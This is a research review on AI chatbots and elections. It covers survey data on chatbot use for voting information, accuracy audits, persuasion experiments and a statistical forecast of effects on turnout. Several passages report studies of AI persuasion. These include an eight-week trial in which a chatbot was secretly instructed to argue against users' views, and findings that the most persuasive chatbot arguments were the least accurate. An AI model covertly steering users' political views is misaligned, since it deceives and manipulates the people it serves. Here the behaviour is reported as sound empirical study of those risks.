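*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives more detail from the same survey. Among the 427 respondents who used chatbots for this purpose, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. The same share, 40%, asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, which is the help most likely to get somebody to vote. These people make up only about 3% of all adults. Because the sample of chatbot users is small, the percentages for this group are uncertain by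 almost 6 points either way.

Some voters use chatbots to research minor races that get little news coverage. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (Maham Javaid, 2026) describes several of them, including Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. In 1952, by contrast, people with television knew less about their House candidates than people without it. But interviews cannot show how common such chatbot use is, and someone who spends hours studying his ballot was probably going to vote anyway.

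### How accurate the answers are

Chatbots have become more accurate on basic voting questions. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the non-profit States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on questions about registration, polling places, dates and candidates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the report found no factual errors in 402 answers covering three states.

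Many of the correct answers were incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and more were still filing, accounted for much of this omission. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, but in 88.2% of those about polling places, presumably because it could not identify a polling place without the user's address.

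Chatbots made no errors in that test, but they have made errors on harder requests. CITP cites a *Washington Post* test from October 2026 in which six chatbots wrote voter guides, sometimes inventing races or misidentifying candidates. A voter guide covers many candidates and their positions, so it leaves far more room for error than a question about a registration deadline. On the eve of the election, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also reported that chatbots were giving wrong voting information and recommending candidates.

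CITP found that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In the last days before the election, its researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same questions to ChatGPT through each user's account, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

Turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, as rated by two AI models that were not shown which setting had produced each answer. The answers differed in what they emphasised, and CITP calls the analysis preliminary. A shift this small could still matter if it accumulated over many conversations, but members of the Rutgers panel averaged only a few political conversations a year.

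Users seldom check ChatGPT's political answers within the conversation. In the Rutgers panel, only 0.22% of political conversations included a request for evidence, and 0.36% included a source that the user had supplied. Some users may have checked elsewhere, so these figures are a lower limit on how often people check.

### Chatbot use and turnout

None of these surveys and audits can show whether chatbots changed turnout in 2026. Pew's interviews ended more than two weeks before election day, and CITP asked people which Senate candidate they intended to vote for, not whether they had voted. The chat logs contain no voting records.

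Researchers could match a survey panel to public voting records, as they did for Facebook's experiment in 2010, to find out whether chatbot users voted more or less than others. The comparison would not show whether chatbots caused the difference. Chatbot users are younger than the average adult, which would lower their turnout regardless of any effect from chatbots, and people who ask about the election are already interested in it, which would raise turnout. Prior had the same problem when studying Americans who chose to pay for cable. A trial that randomly offered people a chatbot for election questions would avoid it.

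### AI answers in search results

Chatbots compete directly with search engines. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT now seek information, roughly as many as ask for help with writing. In Pew's February survey, about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information. Pew reports this figure as a share of all adults, though NPR describes it as a share of chatbot users.

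Google and other search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 59% of adults said they saw these summaries often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% a year earlier, though some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. Another 18% saw them sometimes, so about five times as many people see AI summaries at least sometimes as get news from chatbots at least sometimes.

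These summaries seem to reduce visits to other websites. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that Google users who saw a summary in March 2025 were less likely to click through to another site. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google decides which searches get one, and a question with a short factual answer might lead to fewer clicks anyway.

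The staggered launch of the summaries offers a better test. Google introduced them in the United States in 2024, months before it did so in much of Europe. Researchers could compare visits to news sites in the two groups of countries before and after each launch, as Gentzkow compared counties that got television early and late. This comparison assumes that news traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful because the United States held a presidential election a few months after the launch there. The extra interest in news could hide a loss of readers to AI.

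Changes within one country could also help. States United noticed that around 2 February 2026 Google began replacing its summaries for many election questions with a plain list of links, while other kinds of questions still seemed to get summaries. Comparing visits to election sites before and after that date could show how many readers the summaries had been keeping away. But Google switched back and forth for some weeks, and interest in elections rises as primaries approach, so the comparison would need to include similar searches that kept their summaries.

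News organisations were losing their place before chatbots became popular. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes a Pew poll on where Americans turn first when they want information about a breaking news event:

| First source | 2018 | Latest poll |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred news organisation | 54% | 36% |
| Search engine | 15% | 28% |
| Social media | 9% | 19% |
| Family, friends or acquaintances | not reported | 5% |
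| AI chatbot | not asked | 1% |

Most of the lost share went to search engines and social media. But people who turn first to a search engine may now read an AI summary instead of opening a news story, so AI may be replacing more news reading than the 1% suggests.

Chatbots replace some conversations too. Zhao and colleagues' trial suggested that some people who give up AI go back to asking friends, family or colleagues. Johnson went over his ballot with ChatGPT rather than with a friend or relative. Facebook's election message raised turnout only when it showed the faces of friends who had voted. A voter who consults a chatbot alone might therefore get better information but less encouragement to vote, though none of these studies tested this.

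### Local news in AI answers

The television evidence suggests that losing local news matters most for turnout, because few other sources cover local candidates. AI could bring local reporting to people who never subscribed to a local newspaper, or it could draw away the subscribers who fund that reporting.

States United counted the links in answers to election questions from ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which gives a rough idea of the sources they draw on. Of the 3,481 links in the second round of answers, 41.5% led to state and local government sites, 23.6% to non-profit organisations and 12.3% to Wikipedia. At most 23% led to commercial news outlets, local and national, and that remainder also includes Reddit and YouTube. ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor contained an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links each. The questions were mostly about procedures and lists of candidates,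 which official sites and Wikipedia cover well, so local newspapers might appear more often in answers about what candidates have done.

Wikipedia or a local newspaper can supply information for many AI answers and still lose readers, because people may not click the links. Pew's surveys cover news in general and Lieb's finding covers clicks on all kinds of websites, so neither shows whether local newspapers are losing readers to AI.

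AI could reduce local news reading even if people spend little time with it. Television displaced newspapers partly by taking up people's evenings, whereas an AI summary can displace a newspaper article by making it unnecessary, which saves the reader time. Someone who searches for the date of a school board election may get only the date from the summary, while the local newspaper's article would also have described the candidates. In the formula from the television section, the time spent on the new medium, $h$, is close to zero, but the time lost by the newspaper, $d_k$, is not.

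Newspapers that lose readers may also produce less for AI to summarise. American newspapers cut original reporting when television took their readers and advertising. In Johnson's conversation, ChatGPT could describe the incumbent senator's record on immigration in some detail, but it told him that less material was publicly available about her challenger, so it had avoided guessing the challenger's position. A chatbot can make existing coverage of a minor race easier to find, but it cannot replace a reporter who would have interviewed the candidates.

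## Experiments on chatbots, political knowledge and taking part

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, which separates its effect from the interests of the people who would choose to use one. Most of these trials measure what people know or think about politics, and very few record whether they go on to vote or take part in any other way.

### Chatbots and search engines

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated the statements again in the same session.

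Both groups ended up believing more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. In the researchers' regression, the gap between belief in true and false statements was about 0.67, and researching a topic widened it by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added another 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval is too wide to establish Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that the two work equally well, because they had decided in advance to treat only differences of up to 0.05 either way as negligible. The chatbots could have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Chatbot users finished their research slightly faster, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search.

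In another trial with 1,711 people, the same team instructed GPT-4o either to flatter the user's existing views or to argue for one side. People's beliefs about the facts changed about as much as they did with the ordinary version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* cautions that the trials covered one country and a few models in short sessions, and that chatbots' behaviour changes with each release.

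Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar result from two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, but about as much as people who used Google.

A chatbot's sources may matter more than the conversation. *The News with ChatGPT* compared 592,008 news articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved for political queries in eleven countries, and found that GPT-4o's were less relevant and more controversial. The study then randomly assigned 921 people in the United States and India to different ways of searching the news. Those who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more but were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

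In all these trials, the researchers told everybody to look up a political topic. In the television studies, people's own choices were crucial, because early television reduced their knowledge by drawing them away from sources that covered politics. These trials can estimate how much people learn from a few minutes with a chatbot, but not how much time they would choose to spend on politics or which newspaper they would stop reading.

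### What people remember a week later

The most detailed test of whether knowledge lasts comes from California's November 2024 election. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions using the state's 144-page official voter guide. They randomly gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or an online version of the guide, and asked them five questions about a ballot measure. On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, voters with the chatbot got 89% right and voters with the guide got 76%. On easier questions there was no difference.

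The 13.7-point gain reflects people's ability to find answers more than their knowledge, because they could consult the chatbot during the quiz. About a third of their 6,805 messages were pasted quiz questions. About a week later, 1,169 participants answered similar questions without help, and the two groups scored almost the same (an estimated difference of −0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7).

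The chatbot made people more curious at first. Chatbot users spent 45 seconds on a question of their own choosing, compared with 25 for people with the guide, and 12% clicked through to read about another ballot measure, compared with 7%. But the chatbot did not make them noticeably more likely to return to their source during the following week.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether a chatbot could teach people to spot falsehoods on their own. More than 4,000 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with misleading captions. One group worked through each caption with a fact-checking chatbot that asked questions before giving its verdict. Others saw links to sources, a written explanation or no correction.

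Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the uncorrected group at telling true from false, by 0.097 standard deviations. All three kinds of correction made people a little less willing to share false claims. A week later, without help, the chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the uncorrected group, though this decline was only marginally significant. Jaidka and colleagues see signs that the chatbot may have left people in India worse at judging new claims. Across the three countries, the simpler reading is that the benefit disappeared, since the initial lead was about 0.07 points and the fall left the two groups roughly level.

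### Who learns most

Prior found that cable and the internet widened the knowledge gap between people who liked news and those who did not. Chatbots might do the same if the most interested people ask the best questions. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (*Learning Through Dialogue*, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed issues such as crime and unemployment with a chatbot that acted as a tutor. People who felt able to understand and influence politics gained more from longer conversations.

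Every participant used a chatbot, so the study did not compare chatbots with anything else. The researchers also did not assign the length or depth of the conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains why this matters even in a proper experiment. If researchers assign a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to the same rude chatbot, they will have very different conversations. Random assignment identifies the effect of being offered the chatbot, but a comparison between the conversations that followed also reflects who was talking.

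In the BallotBot trial, by contrast, the chatbot helped some of the less informed. Ash and colleagues asked people how much money they would want to answer another question. Among people who had known little about the measure, those with the chatbot asked for 6 cents (14%) less, but only if they had seen their score on the first quiz. This result comes from one of several subgroups, so it is weak evidence that chatbots narrow the gap.

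### One conversation against eight weeks

A single conversation with a chatbot designed to persuade can move opinions more than a political advertisement does. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Some of the effect lasted more than a month.

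*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers a much larger set of British experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages. Arguments packed with information worked best, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025).

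In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice features and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks so they would get used to it.

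They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. During the final survey, one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

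The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.07. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the survey question had been a ballot proposal, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Many users never saw the chatbot's hidden argument about basic income. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but by the end 40% of them had still not seen a mention. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on work and money.

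Rarity accounts for only part of the tenfold gap. The estimates in the paper allow a rough breakdown:

| What is measured | Effect in standard deviations | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation, immediately afterwards | 0.36 | |
| Hidden argument, among people it reached who had an opening for it in the last day | 0.14 | 2.6 times smaller |
| Hidden argument, among everyone it reached | 0.068 | 2.1 times smaller |
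| Hidden argument, averaged over everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 2.0 times smaller |

The last step uses the same arithmetic that separates the effect of access to television from the effect of use. Assignment raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 points, and 0.034 divided by 0.51 is about 0.067. The step before it probably reflects fading. The first step probably reflects the weakness of the hidden argument, since the chatbot spent a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 when it argued openly. It is uncertain how much to attribute to fading and how much to weakness, because the people with a recent opening were not a random group.

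Laboratory effects cannot be scaled up simply by counting users. Multiplying 0.36 by the 51% of users the argument reached gives 0.18, still five times the effect that Velez and colleagues measured. A forecaster would also need to know how long the persuasive conversations last, how soon people forget them and who has them. Repeating the message does not necessarily help. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but it had no greater effect on them.

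Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and few Americans have firm opinions on basic income. But the chatbot was also instructed to be discreet and had no special training in persuasion, which made the task harder. A company that argued more forcefully would risk driving users away. Even when the chatbot was discreet, users who received the hidden argument rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

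The result is weaker evidence about people who raise politics themselves. Someone who goes through a whole ballot with a chatbot has a long, focused conversation much like those in the laboratory, but such conversations are rare, and the people who have them tend to be the most interested in politics and the hardest to persuade. An ordinary chatbot is also not trying to persuade them.

### Signing petitions and giving money

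Chatbots can get people to act as well as change their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to talk for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. The petitions covered topics such as proportional representation, child poverty and nuclear disarmament. Signing required people to enter their name and email address on a petition page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as recycling, and then had the same chance to sign.

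In a first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In a second, with 9,950 responses in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points. People in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. These effects are at least as large as those in most earlier experiments on petitions, including some in which canvassers met people face to face.

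The chatbots changed what people did without necessarily changing their opinions. Effects on opinion were largest among people who had not supported the petition, while effects on signing were largest among those who already had. The chatbot versions that changed opinion most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, but this finding is less certain because it compares only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other. With 8 versions, the true correlation between the two effects could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

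The second experiment also gives evidence on whether information leads people to take part. A chatbot that focused on facts about the issue was the best or nearly the best at changing opinions but the worst at gaining signatures. Even so, it raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine every technique. Because all the persuasive chatbots asked people to sign, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the request.

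Signing a petition takes a minute, and people could do it as soon as the conversation ended, whereas voting or joining a group takes more effort and may come weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that campaigns could get many people to talk to a chatbot for seven minutes without paying them. If 2% of adults had such a conversation, a 20-point increase in signing among them would raise the share of all adults who signed by 0.4 points.

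### Voting

Few trials have tested whether a chatbot gets people to vote, and the best evidence of an increase predates ChatGPT. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, studied Resistbot, a service that turned people's text messages into faxes to Congress. Before an election in 2019, Resistbot reminded a random selection of its users to vote and told them where and when. The reminder raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Unpublished experiments with the service in 2018 had found smaller but statistically significant increases.

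Resistbot's reminder had a larger effect than Facebook's 2010 election message, which raised turnout only when it showed friends' faces. Perhaps Resistbot's users paid more attention because they already relied on the service for politics. A reminder that an organisation sends to its supporters is very different from a general chatbot that responds only when asked.

Newer trials with language models rely on what people say about their own voting. In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested a chatbot based on Ballotpedia, a non-partisan election reference site, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used it were more likely to say they would vote and chose candidates who better matched their policy views. The published account, *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026),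 also concerns intentions, and people often say they will vote and then do not.

Ash and colleagues also asked people after the election whether they had voted. Reported turnout was lower among people with the chatbot than in the comparison group, by 2.3 points in the presidential election (standard error 1.8) and 0.7 points on the ballot measure they had studied (standard error 2.3). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The trial could reliably have detected only an effect of about 5 points or more on presidential turnout, which is larger than most effects economists have measured for broadband. More than a third of the original participants had dropped out, and 93% of the comparison group said they had voted for president, which left little room for an increase.

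None of these experiments measured voter registration or contact with officials. The University of Maryland planned a better test of election help for the November 2026 midterms. Residents of Montgomery County would use a chatbot called VIOLETS, search official information themselves or answer unrelated questions. The two comparison groups would let the researchers separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of getting any election information at all.

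### Campaign chatbots and political opponents

Campaigns that use chatbots to contact voters may damage their own reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the campaign used a human or a chatbot, and whether it offered information or tried to persuade.

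People in both countries found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human campaigner, by nearly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. But they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. Participants only read a short description, so the experiment shows how people react to the idea of such contact, not whether they would answer a real message or vote less often after receiving one.

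Chatbots can also briefly soften people's feelings about their political opponents. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that took on a party identity and a position on an issue the participant had chosen. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced the gap in warmth people felt towards the two parties by 11%, compared with talking to one from their own party that agreed. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced the gap by nearly 7%, mainly because people felt cooler towards their own side.

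Participants did not change their positions on the issue. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. Participants also found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have them.

AI can instead help two people talk to each other. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages while participants discussed a divisive subject online. They could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant improved the quality of the conversations and strengthened participants' commitment to hearing the other side. Neither experiment tested whether better feelings lead anyone to attend a meeting or join a group.

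### What trials of individuals miss

Trials that assign chatbots to scattered individuals leave the rest of their political world as it was. Suppose that whether person $i$ in town $g$ votes depends on two things:

$$Y_{ig} = \alpha + \beta D_i + \gamma S_g + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

$D_i$ equals 1 if the person uses a chatbot, and $S_g$ is the share of the town that does. The constant $\alpha$ is turnout in a town without chatbots, and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ is everything else. The effect on the user is $\beta$, and the effect on the whole town, including people who never use a chatbot, is $\gamma$. A trial that compares users and non-users in the same towns measures only $\beta$, because both groups have the same $S_g$.

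In an invented example, let $\beta$ be +1 percentage point, because chatbots help people understand the ballot, and let $\gamma$ be −4 points, because the local newspaper loses readers and cuts its election coverage. If half the town uses chatbots, the cuts lower everyone's turnout by 2 points. Turnout then falls by 1 point among users and 2 points among non-users, or 1.5 points overall. A perfectly run trial would correctly measure the 1-point benefit of using a chatbot but miss the fall in both groups. Comparing this town with one that had no chatbots would reveal the fall.

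A trial with a few thousand participants is too small to make newspapers cut their reporting, as American ones did after television arrived, or to change how parties organise. Broadband helped the Five Star Movement to organise in Italy only because many potential supporters were online at once. If campaigns spend less on canvassers because chatbots are cheaper, people who never talk to a chatbot will also get fewer visits from canvassers.

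Friends can make the effect larger instead of reversing it. The researchers estimated that more than four-fifths of the votes produced by Facebook's election message were cast by recipients' friends, and comparing only recipients with non-recipients would have missed those votes. The experiments in which people gave up Facebook also miss effects on friends, as does the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, although that trial is more realistic than a survey in other ways.

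Researchers could measure both effects by randomizing towns as well as people. They could offer a chatbot to most residents of some randomly chosen towns and to few residents of others, then estimate $\gamma$ by comparing non-users across the two groups of towns. The trial would need many towns, because each provides only one observation of what happens to its newspaper, and it would have to run long enough for newspapers and local parties to respond. None of the trials described here used this design.

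## Calculating a range for AI's effect on turnout

Nobody has measured the effect of chatbots on turnout, so a forecast has to start from earlier media. The simplest method is to multiply an earlier medium's estimated effect by the size of the chatbot rollout, but this can give absurd answers.

### One scale for the old estimates

Gavazza and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of broadband subscriptions lowered turnout in English local elections by 0.21 points. Between 2003 and 2011, the share of British households with broadband rose 68 points, from 6% to 74%, which implies a loss of about 14 points (0.21 × 68). Average turnout in the English wards was 43%, so broadband would have reduced turnout by the equivalent of about a third of that average. In Norway, Ellingsen and colleagues found that a 41-point rise in subscriptions raised turnout by 3.77 points, which implies a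 gain of about 9 points if every household subscribed. Average turnout in the Norwegian municipalities was 63%, so broadband would have brought about a quarter of non-voters to the polls.

Both calculations assume much larger changes in subscriptions than the researchers observed. Within an English local authority, the whole range of rainfall changed subscriptions by about 10.5 percentage points, so a 68-point rise is more than six times as large. In Norway, going from no coverage to full coverage raised subscriptions by about 15 points, so a rise from zero to full take-up is nearly seven times as large. Households that subscribed because the line had become available or reliable may also have reacted differently to broadband from those that would have subscribed anyway.

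The choice of method matters almost as much as the extrapolation. Because the English regression uses the logarithm of turnout, a coefficient $\beta$ implies a change of $43\,(e^{0.68\beta}-1)$ points for a 68-point rise in subscriptions, starting from average turnout:

| How Gavazza and colleagues estimated $\beta$ | $\beta$ | Implied change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression with controls | −0.12 | −3.4 |
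| Corrected for likely unmeasured differences between wards | −0.51 | −12.5 |
| Using rainfall as an instrument | −0.69 | −16.1 |

The middle row assumes that unmeasured differences between wards bias the result in proportion to the measured ones. The loss from the rainfall estimate is slightly larger here than 14 points because the figure of 0.21 comes from spreading the effect evenly over a 100-point rise.

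The effect of access, measured from no coverage to full coverage, is a safer common scale because researchers observed places close to both ends of it. On this scale, broadband lowered turnout by 3.6 points in the West German municipalities that Falck and colleagues studied and raised it by 1.3 points in Norway. Gavazza and colleagues measured only subscriptions, which they give as one reason their estimates are larger than others. For television, the nearest equivalent is having a station for ten years. Gentzkow's yearly estimate for all elections implies that this lowered turnout by 1.4 points.

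Even these access figures are somewhat uncertain. Ellingsen and colleagues calculate that turnout in Norway's 2007 local elections would have been 1.8 points lower without the rollout. But coverage cannot exceed 100%, so their main coefficient implies a difference of at most 1.3 points.

Economists often use a different common scale, the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who could have. Falck and colleagues report that 10.9% of West German voters with broadband access stopped voting, and Ellingsen and colleagues report that broadband brought 12.5% of Norwegian non-voters to the polls. The two figures are similar in size but calculated differently.

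The German figure compares turnout among people with access in the 2000s, about 67.5%, with everybody's turnout in the late 1990s, 75.8%. But the same calculation implies that turnout also fell by about 4.7 points among people without access. Broadband therefore accounts for only 3.6 of the 8.3 points, or about 5% of those who would have voted. The Norwegian figure uses all non-voters as its denominator, although only about half of households subscribed. Dividing by the share who subscribed roughly doubles it, to 25%. The two original figures are close only by coincidence, so 10% to 12% is not a reliable estimate of a new medium's typical persuasion rate.

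### Scaling television by time

Another method assumes that a medium's effect is proportional to the time people spend on it. By Gentzkow's preferred estimate, television had lowered off-year turnout outside the South by 5.6 points by 1970, and in 1950 the average household with a set watched for four and a half hours a day, or 270 minutes. If people spend $m$ minutes a day on AI, the predicted change is

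$$\Delta T = -5.6 \times \frac{m}{270}$$

| Minutes of AI a day | Off-year elections | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 20 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 60 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| 120 | −2.5 | −1.4 |

The presidential column uses Gentzkow's estimate of 3.1 points. For off-years, his three models of television's total effect give a range of −0.3 to −0.7 points for 20 minutes.

The 20 minutes a day is an assumption. The closest measured figure is OpenAI's average of under 15 minutes a day for teenagers on ChatGPT, which would give an effect on turnout of less than 0.3 points. About half of American adults use chatbots, so if users average 20 minutes a day, the average over all adults is about 10 minutes.

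The television figure is based on hours per household, so two adults who each spend 20 minutes with a chatbot would count as 40 minutes, doubling the predicted effect. Television viewing also grew to more than six hours a day by 1975, so dividing the whole loss by the hours watched in 1950 overstates the effect of each hour.

The larger problem is the assumption that an hour has the same effect whatever people watch or read. American households listened to the radio for almost as long each day as they later watched television, yet radio seems to have raised turnout. In Canada, television lowered turnout only where the station was public.

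Norwegians spent 19 minutes a day online in 2000 and 60 in 2007. If broadband caused all of that rise, applying television's effect per minute would predict a fall in turnout of about 0.9 points, but Ellingsen and colleagues found that turnout rose. Predictions based only on time spent can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

The method also leaves out the effects of activities that take almost no time. It would predict almost no effect from an AI summary that replaces a news article. Yet Facebook's election-day message, which took almost no time to read, raised turnout by about as much as the method predicts 20 minutes of AI a day would lower it.

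### Treating rollouts as one family

Instead of picking one precedent, a forecaster can treat past rollouts as a sample from a family of media effects and ask where the next one is likely to fall. Statisticians call this a random-effects model. For rollout $j$,

$$y_j = \mu + u_j + e_j$$

where $y_j$ is the published estimate, $\mu$ is the average effect in the family, $u_j$ is how far this rollout's true effect lies from the average, and $e_j$ is sampling error. The variance of $u_j$ is $\tau^2$, which measures how much true effects differ between rollouts. The variance of $e_j$ is the square of the published standard error, $s_j$.

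The following list puts five estimates on the nearest thing to a common scale:

| Rollout | Change in turnout, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Television, United States, ten years, all elections | −1.36 | 0.41 |
| Broadband, West Germany, full access | −3.56 | 0.99 |
| Broadband, East Germany, full access | +0.73 | 4.17 |
| Broadband, England, 68-point rise in subscriptions | −14.3 | 5.4 |
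| Broadband, Norway, full access | +1.34 | 0.46 |

The figure for England comes from the extrapolation above, with its standard error scaled up in the same way. The list is not a full review. It leaves out Canada, where the effect depended on who owned the station, so a single figure would depend on how many districts had each kind. It leaves out Italy because the estimate changed sign within a few years. It also leaves out the programme in Trento, which mostly made an existing service faster, and studies of radio and newspapers, which measure the effect of an extra radio set or an extra newspaper.

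To estimate $\tau^2$, a common method first weights each estimate by its precision, $w_j = 1/s_j^2$, and adds up the weighted squared distances from the weighted average $\bar{y}$:

$$Q = \sum_j w_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2, \qquad \hat{\tau}^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum_j w_j - \sum_j w_j^2 / \sum_j w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of rollouts. If all five had the same true effect, $Q$ would be about 4, but it is 36.6, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. The formula gives $\hat{\tau} = 2.2$ points. Weighting each rollout by $1/(s_j^2 + \hat{\tau}^2)$ gives an average effect of −1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

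That average says little about the next medium, because the next medium will have its own $u_j$. The 95% prediction interval allows for this:

$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \text{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2} = -1.6 \pm 3.18\sqrt{4.8 + 1.5}$$

The range for AI's effect on turnout runs from a loss of 9.6 points to a gain of 6.5. The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ is 3.18 because five rollouts give only a rough idea of how much effects vary. With many rollouts, it would be close to 2.

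| Cases | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five | −1.6 | −9.6 to +6.5 |
| Without England | −1.0 | −10.9 to +9.0 |
| With Norway's estimate when municipal trends differ (+0.13, standard error 0.83) | −1.8 | −7.8 to +4.2 |
| Twenty invented rollouts with the same average and spread | −1.6 | −6.3 to +3.2 |

Dropping England removes the most extreme estimate but widens the interval. The estimated spread falls slightly, but the multiplier rises from 3.18 to 4.30 because only four cases remain. Using different control variables for Norway alone moves each end of the interval by about two points.

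Collecting more studies would narrow the interval only to a limited extent. If a forecaster knew the average and the spread exactly, the interval would still run from −5.9 to +2.7, because the true effects of new media differ.

This calculation also assumes that AI is comparable to the technologies on the list, and that nothing known in advance suggests its effect would be among the largest or smallest. But people spend far less time on chatbots than they spent on television. The interval therefore applies to a future in which AI has become as large a part of daily life as television or broadband, and is too wide for AI as people use it today.

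### Carrying an estimate to a new setting

If differences between settings explain why effects differ, a forecaster should be able to adjust for them. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible. In the simplest case, their transport formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

$do(x)$ means that the treatment is set to $x$, as in an experiment, rather than observed in people who chose it. $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the distribution of the outcome under condition $z$ in the original study. The formula keeps the effect found under each condition and weights it by $P^*(z)$, which is how common that condition is in the new setting.

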